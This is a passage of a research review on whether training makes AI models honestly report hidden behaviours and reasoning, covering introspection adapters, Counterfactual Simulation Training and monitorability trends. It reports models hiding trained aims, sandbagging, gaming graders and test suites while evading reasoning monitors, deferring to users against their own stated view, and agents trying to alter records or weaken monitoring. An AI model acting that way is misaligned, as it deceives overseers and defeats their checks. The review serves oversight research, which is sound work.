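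The model also had to practise admitting its own errors. When it was trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as text, it disclosed no details of its aims on any task.

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes training agents to flag their own misconduct by calling a reporting tool.

### Introspection Adapters

A model can't look up a habit that exists only in its weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that makes models describe such habits.

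They started from Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of variants, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. One mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, another introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another downplays fire risks. Each behaviour is itself a LoRA correction, Δᵢ, to the original weights *W*. The introspection adapter, *A*, is a second correction that is the same for every variant, so the network computes with

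*W* + Δᵢ + *A*

At each training step, the program loads several variants, asks them about their unusual behaviour, and adjusts only the adapter *A* to make the correct descriptions more probable. The adapter can memorise the whole list of behaviours this way, but it can't store which one a particular variant has, so that information has to come from the variant.

A second stage of training discourages invented descriptions. The adapter describes variants that it did not see in the first stage, and a language model grades each description from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the adapter on pairs of descriptions, making the better one in each pair more likely. To examine a new model, an auditor adds *A* to its weights and asks similar questions. The new model must come from the same original model, but its developers may have fine-tuned it in a very different way.

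The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that their developers had also trained not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An automated investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. (It had ten guesses per model.)

Counting a model as successful if it gives the right description at least once is a lenient standard. In a smaller experiment on two AuditBench behaviours, with an adapter that had not gone through the second stage, models gave the right description in only 22% and 26% of responses, so an auditor would have to pick it out from a majority of wrong or irrelevant ones.

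A model trained to exploit dozens of flaws in the system that scored its answers disclosed 16 of 52 specific behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores. An auditor would probably be most interested in that aim, but would have to infer it from the pattern in the disclosed behaviours.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often describes behaviour a model lacks. They give no overall rate, but one experiment provides a partial measure. They examined two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. With the adapter, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, and AuditBench models that don't sandbag claimed it in 15.8%. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single claim would be right only 19% of the time:

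(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) = 0.19

The details were also unreliable. Typical responses mentioned a password that would restore good performance, which the adapter's training examples had but these two models did not. Many of the reports from the original Llama, which had no added behaviour, also repeated behaviours from the training list.

The adapter seems to bring out information that a model already has. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a minimal adapter in one layer performed 69% as well as the full version, and adding a single fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. One vector can't hold descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the model must supply most of the content. Macar and colleagues similarly found that a single vector made Gemma much better at reporting injected concepts.

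Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of *Looking Inward* (2024), which requires privileged access. A shortcut that complicates the injection experiments is also possible here, because a model trained to bring up tidal pools is likely to do so even when describing its own habits.

### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers planted nearly all of the behaviours and aims in these experiments, which may make them unusually easy to report. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planted behaviour can be easy to detect simply because it is confined to a small part of the network.

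Researchers tested honesty training on falsehoods they had not planted. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to have the knowledge. Fine-tuning them on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects made truthful answers more common, though no technique in the study removed the false ones entirely. So the willingness to answer honestly carries over to some extent. However, the test concerned facts about the world, and a model may know much less about its own dispositions.

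Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models know very little about theirs. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. These are the average correlations with the models' measured behaviour:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
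| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The other models' answers about *themselves*, averaged | 0.35 |

The models seem to judge themselves by a general picture of how AI assistants behave, adjusted in their own favour. For behaviours where a high rate would be harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than a generic agent's. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over smaller ones.

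*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. When 14 models chose an option to describe their usual behaviour on everyday tasks, their choices matched their observed behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave might account for much of that margin.

This is far from the correlations of about 0.7 for untrained preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for such differences. A model uses the weight it gives to noise every time it chooses a condo, so training can connect a report to that weight. But no single computation represents how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so a report of that frequency has nothing to be based on.

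Models seem able to report large changes in their overall character. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training has the side effect of making a model harmful much more broadly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after such training and less harmful after corrective training, though the effect was weaker when the narrow training used code. The paper recommends using these self-reports to supplement behavioural tests but warns that they are not sufficient for oversight. Asking the same models about AI assistants in general would be a useful check, since a model trained into bad behaviour may give darker answers about everything.

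If training makes a model admit planted faults, that is good evidence that the model will disclose more of what it can already put into words. It is much weaker evidence that the model's denials are true, because a model that has learned to confess every aim in its prompt may still sincerely deny a tendency it cannot report.

### Who can label an honest answer

Training a model directly to report faults that researchers did not plant would require examples of honest reports about such faults, and someone would have to decide which reports are honest.

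Training labels have to match what the model believes, even when the belief is false. Li and colleagues showed this with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to correctly call those answers false, its tendency to disclose hidden aims mostly disappeared. Much of that tendency returned when they trained the model to call the answers true. The truth is a reasonable stand-in for the model's belief on school trivia, but when the question is whether a model has a hidden aim, researchers may know neither the truth nor what the model believes.

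*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that observing a model's behaviour may also fail to show whether it is being deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model prompted to act as a deceiver may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, which would make its false statement sincere. The same doubts apply to a model's answer to "did you just lie?".

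Even when researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, the model may not believe it has that fault. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models with trained-in deceptive behaviour and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. It also found that Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of Shenoy and colleagues' main adapter, was unreliable at introspection. If a model has a habit but no belief about it, its denial is not a lie, and training that treats the denial as a lie may only teach the model to recite a description of the habit.

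Cooney and colleagues therefore trained new models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. This method gives much firmer labels, but only for beliefs that a model writes down. They point out that the difficulty is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection.

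An automatic lie detector could supply the labels, but training would then reward any statement the detector does not flag. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) added a detector to the labelling step and found that a model may become honest or learn to evade the detector. A detector also scores only what a model asserts, and according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

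Training on measured behaviour avoids the question of belief. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models learned to predict it, but only for the kinds of question in the training data. The training also changed the behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and learns to report that figure. If the same training lowers the rate to 20%, the report is out of date. Measuring again and retraining may change the rate again.

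Atkinson and colleagues tried to check models' reports of their preferences without reading the reports. For each of 64 small adapters, they measured how much each part contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences, then compared the two patterns. If both tasks draw on the same stored preference, the patterns should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. The two groups overlap too much for the measure to show whether a single model reports accurately. Validating the measure also requires cases in which researchers can check the reports independently. The study compared them with preferences inferred from the models' choices, but a hidden aim may not show in any behaviour that researchers can measure.

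## Whether training makes the written reasoning a truer account

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer, whereas it gives a self-report afterwards and only if asked. People and automated monitors already read the chain of thought to find out why a model did something. Training a model to plan, criticise itself or state its confidence changes this text, and readers like the more structured versions, but such training doesn't reward the model for naming what determined its answer. A few recent methods do, and they build on a test that detects when the written reasoning leaves out the cause of the answer.

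### Planting a cue

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers A the first time and B the second, the cue probably made the difference, so the experimenter reads the reasoning given for B. That reasoning is faithful if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason, and unfaithful if it presents B as though the question alone had led there.

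*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively, to support a conclusion they seem to have reached already. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) credits that paper with drawing wide attention to the problem. Training models to reason at length has not solved it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in the prompt without a matching increase in how often their written reasoning discloses this.

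A single change of answer can be due to chance. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will give different answers on two runs 48% of the time, even without a cue. Hase and Potts mostly avoid this by having the model take its most probable token at every step. But almost any extra sentence might change the answer of a model that is nearly undecided, so a neutral sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

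Silence about a cue is also ambiguous. Hase and Potts cite a 2025 paper by Zaman and Srivastava whose title states that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to look for arguments for B. If it finds one that is good and settles the question, the written reasoning includes the immediate cause of the answer but omits the earlier one. The omission still matters to an overseer who wants to know what the model will do when the professor is wrong.

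Altering a step in the reasoning, as in the experiments on self-critique, shows whether the text contributes to the answer. But reasoning that contributes to the answer can still fail to mention the professor.

### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Hase and Potts turn the cue test into a training reward. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict how the same model would answer a slightly different version of the question.

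It starts with pairs of inputs. In the main version, one input is a question with a cue, and the other, the counterfactual, is the same question without it. The cues include the user's own opinion, an outside authority and a fake answer key. Six cues are used in training and another six only in tests. Every question has two options, so any change of answer is either towards the cue or away from it. The cue points to the wrong option 80% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time, and the test cues changed them 16% of the time.

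The model answers both inputs, reasoning in writing each time. A second language model, the simulator, then reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

*F* = 1 if *g*(*x*, *r*, *y*, *x*′) = *y*′, otherwise 0

Here *x* is the question with the cue, *r* is the reasoning, *y* is the answer, *x*′ is the question without the cue, *y*′ is the answer to *x*′, and *g* is the simulator.

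Suppose the model answers B when the prompt includes the professor's opinion and A when it doesn't. If the model's reasoning contains only arguments for B, the simulator will wrongly predict B for the prompt without the opinion. If the model writes that the evidence favours A but that it will defer to the professor, the simulator will correctly predict A. Now suppose the model answers B both times. If it writes that it followed the professor, the simulator will wrongly predict A, so the method penalises the model for inventing an influence as well as for hiding one.

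Another simulator attempts the same prediction without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning helped if only the simulator that read it is right, and misled if only that simulator is wrong.

When the reasoning is unfaithful, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly, and with cues it nearly always succeeds. If 80 of 100 chains of thought are faithful at first and rewriting fixes 18 of the other 20, there are 98 good examples to train on.

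The loss is contrastive, which means that it uses the good and bad versions together:

*L* = −*R* log *p*(faithful) − 0.4*R* log(1 − *p*(unfaithful) + *ε*)

The first term falls as the model assigns more probability to the faithful reasoning and its answer, and the second falls as it assigns less to the unfaithful version. The small number *ε* keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* is 5 when the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

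A simulator that can't see the reasoning rarely guesses that a cue changed the answer, so seeing the reasoning usually helps only when the model gave in to the cue. Giving those examples extra weight can therefore teach the model to follow cues as well as to admit their influence. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence about constant in large models, and a higher weight could raise that rate.

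In one example, a user has eaten a doughnut their husband was saving, asks whether this was wrong, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasons that the act is minor and agrees with the user. After training, its reasoning calls the act inconsiderate and says the answer would be yes, then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. (Hase and Potts write that the earlier reasoning does not mention the user's opinion. It does mention it, but does not give it as a reason for the answer.)

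The trained model defers to the user as much as before, and a reader can now see it doing so. But the training may have changed how the model reaches its answer, not just how it describes the process. Before training, the user's opinion may have affected how serious the offence seemed. Afterwards, the model works out its own view first and then overrides it. It can do this without examining any internal state, because both steps are in the text and the answer follows from the second. An overseer benefits either way, but only an account of the old process would show that the model could report on its hidden reasoning.

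### What the training achieved

When Hase and Potts test for the influence of cues, the simulator serves as a monitor. It can miss an influence or report one that wasn't there. Its recall is the share of influenced answers that it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. G-mean combines them:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

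On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept the false-positive rate below 3%. At a false-positive rate of 3%, G-mean would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92.

Like the critic that approves everything, a monitor that never reports an influence can have high accuracy, but its G-mean is zero. A monitor that always reports one also scores zero. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product without the square root, which would make the two SNLI scores 0.12 and 0.84.

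G-mean does not depend on how often cues change answers, but the share of warnings that are correct does. At 87% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, 94% of warnings are correct if cues change 35% of answers, but only 23% are correct if cues change 1% of answers.

Across four datasets, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points with the cues used in training. On MMLU the gain was about 35 points. These are G-mean points, although they appear in the abstract as "accuracy points". The monitor without access to the reasoning did no better after training, so the improvement came from the written reasoning. Accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than two points.

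The habit carried over to new subjects. Hase and Potts trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU alone and measured its G-mean on three other sets of questions:

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| ARC (science) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| ETHICS-commonsense (everyday moral judgments) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training for it. The best of four prompts, which described the simulator test, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made little difference.

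Rewriting also beat pure reinforcement learning with the same reward. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten to get there. On cues absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. A rewritten example shows the model what its reasoning should have contained, while a reward indicates only that the reasoning failed.

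The closest earlier method to CST is verbalisation fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both methods have a language model rewrite reasoning to state a cue's influence, then train on the result. Verbalisation fine-tuning uses a judge to select examples for rewriting, based on whether the reasoning appears to show an influence. CST instead tests whether a reader of the reasoning can predict the model's other answer, and it also trains against the bad examples. In a comparison by Hase and Potts on MMLU, CST raised G-mean by 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5.

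The gains were much smaller without cues. In a second version of CST, another language model writes related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different material. The simulator predicts the model's answers to these from its reasoning on the original question. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and part of that did not come from the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator that saw only the model's answer also improved, because the answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

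### Disclosure in general, or familiar kinds of cue

The success with unseen cues suggests that the model learned more than six memorised acknowledgements. But like the old cues, each new one put something in the prompt that favoured one of the two answers. A model could handle all of them by learning to mention anything outside the question that points to an answer. That rule would be useful for oversight, but it is narrower than a general tendency to disclose what shaped the answer.

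The skill can be narrow. CST raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, which count against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect in a fake code comment. Dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as persuading cues, which changed 22%.

Hase and Potts trained the model on the same four dissuading cues that they used in the test, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. The model fitted the training examples perfectly and still failed on new questions. With only two options, saying that A is wrong means that B is right, so a model that generally understood what had swayed it should have managed both kinds of cue. Hase and Potts cite earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. That may explain the failure, but the written reasoning would still leave out the cue's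 influence.

In another experiment, they reversed the pairs, so that the model first answered a plain question and the cue appeared only in the counterfactual. To help the simulator, the reasoning now had to describe in advance how a cue would affect the answer. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss, and might explain how it would treat a fake answer comment when the counterfactual quoted a professor. It had learned a set of topics to bring up, but it could not tell from the question which one would matter.

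This is a hard test, since no model could predict which of several cues would appear. The same difficulty may explain why training on general counterfactuals achieved so little, because those questions could also change in many ways the model could not predict. Hase and Potts draw a similar lesson and recommend choosing counterfactuals carefully. They also found no transfer between the two kinds of training.

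To show a general tendency to disclose influences, researchers would have to test influences that nobody placed in the prompt as a cue. For example, a model might give job applications lower scores when they have a certain kind of name. Researchers could swap the names, see which scores change, and check whether the reasoning on the original application mentions the name's effect. A model trained only on cues involving professors and answer keys might well leave it out, because a name is part of the application and doesn't look like an outside hint. Hase and Potts acknowledge that their cues are somewhat artificial and that they have not tied their tests to a specific threat.

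### The danger of rewarding what the reasoning contains

Many researchers oppose any reward based on the content of reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model whenever a monitor sees misconduct in its reasoning can backfire. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by leaving the misconduct out of its reasoning. If it learns to do the second, it continues to misbehave and the monitor detects less of it.

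For this reason, OpenAI has committed not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the reasoning of its frontier models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The commitment covers even harmless-looking goals, such as making the text shorter, more readable or more consistent in style, because these could also separate the text from the model's actual reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, similarly call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. By this standard, Metacognition as Reward applies the kind of pressure they worry about, because a grader scores the model's written plan and list of facts.

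CST also trains on the content of reasoning, but its reward depends on comparing a simulator's predicted answer with the model's actual answer, which pleasing text can't change. If the model changes its answer for the professor and writes an argument for B that doesn't mention the professor, the simulator predicts B and the model is penalised. The same omission would satisfy the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiments. CST also doesn't penalise the deference itself, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

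That reply holds for the tested questions. The reward does not cover influences that no counterfactual varies, and the model could learn that it can omit those without losing reward. The simulator is also a language model, so the two models could in principle settle on phrases that help the simulator predict the answer but mean little to a person. Rewriting in plain language makes this less likely, since the good examples state the influence explicitly. A developer who combined CST with a penalty for giving in to cues would bring back the original problem, because admitting an influence would then lower the reward.

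Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid monitors and labels altogether. They report that earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly gave limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal says little about how the reasoning should change. Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with its own output, and each output *o* with its reasoning *z* earns

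reward = [log *p*(*o* | *z*) − log(average of *p*(*o* | *z*ₖ))] / length of *o*

where the average runs over all the chains *z*ₖ written for that prompt. Suppose an output one token long has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the probability were 0.3 after every chain, the reasoning would reveal nothing about the output and earn nothing.

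The method caps the reward for reasoning chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. It also limits how much training can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could earn rewards by giving old phrases private new meanings.

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Many of its programs passed those tests but failed hidden ones, which counted as hacks. These figures show how well a monitor then detected the hacks, with G-mean calculated from the other two columns:

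| Model | Hacks caught | False alarms | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.12 |
| After the new training, no limit on change | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.66 |
| After the new training, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.60 |

The version without the limit has the higher G-mean but raises five times as many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 programs were hacks, the monitor would catch 27 and wrongly flag about 190 honest programs without the limit, and would catch 19 and wrongly flag 37 with it. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, which also produced more programs that genuinely worked. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, since a model they rewarded only for length wrote about as much, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks.

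The method also repaired some of the damage from training a model to write less. After 200 steps of that training, gpt-oss-120b's average score for complete and readable reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered only 42% of the loss on academic questions and 24% on competition mathematics, so the abstract's claim that it recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates these results.

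Reasoning can make an output easy to predict without explaining how the model reached it. If a model copies 408 from a hint and its reasoning ends "so 17 × 24 is 408", anyone can predict the output from that line. The information reward doesn't distinguish this from a case where the model calculated the answer, whereas CST does so by removing the hint and checking what happens. The information reward is better suited to helping an overseer predict what a model is about to do, as with the programs. Still, Anwar and colleagues report that their gains correlate with better faithfulness and that the trained models' answers depended more on their reasoning.

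### Models that need to write less

Training can make written reasoning a truer account only if the model does the important reasoning in the text. Models struggle to evade monitors when chain of thought is necessary, according to the title of a paper by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that Hase and Potts cite. A monitor can read any calculation that a model has to write out, but for calculations the model can do internally, the monitor depends on the model's tendency to describe them.

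In 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning also did better in practical settings than those that saw only actions. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what went into their chains of thought. It considered this good news, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide things in it.

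The outlook has worsened since then. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues study two abilities that make models harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling their written reasoning when told to. They find that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase their control over it. They call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

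The result on pretraining is especially awkward because a developer can't easily avoid this cause. Wang and colleagues measure pretraining by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and the purpose of pretraining is to lower it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability, and urges all frontier laboratories to publish how the two are related in their own models. draganover adds that architecture can strengthen the effect, and cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, like the much smaller one that Kirin tested.

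OpenAI has promised not to put direct pressure on reasoning text, but pretraining, architecture, ordinary reinforcement learning and model-written data can all change what the text reveals, even if no reward targets it. Reinforcement learning may not always change it in the same direction, since an earlier OpenAI study found that models had less control over their reasoning after more post-training. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes GPT-6 Astra's system card as reporting that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year, monitoring reasoning will very probably no longer serve its current purpose.

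The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

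The Chinese technology news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits that finding to explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

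The same article reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. This complicates cue tests, because a fake answer key looks a lot like part of an experiment. A model could learn to be candid only when a prompt resembles a faithfulness test and still get an excellent G-mean. Less conspicuous influences, such as the names on job applications, would test these models better.

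AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents recently tried to alter their own records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning stayed transparent.

CST and similar training could help most with problems that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, where an honest account depends on habit. That habit may not last. Hase and Potts did not combine CST with training for correct answers, so we don't know from their results whether ordinary reinforcement learning would weaken it afterwards. Researchers could find out by training a model with CST, then rewarding only correct answers, and repeating the test with unseen cues at intervals.
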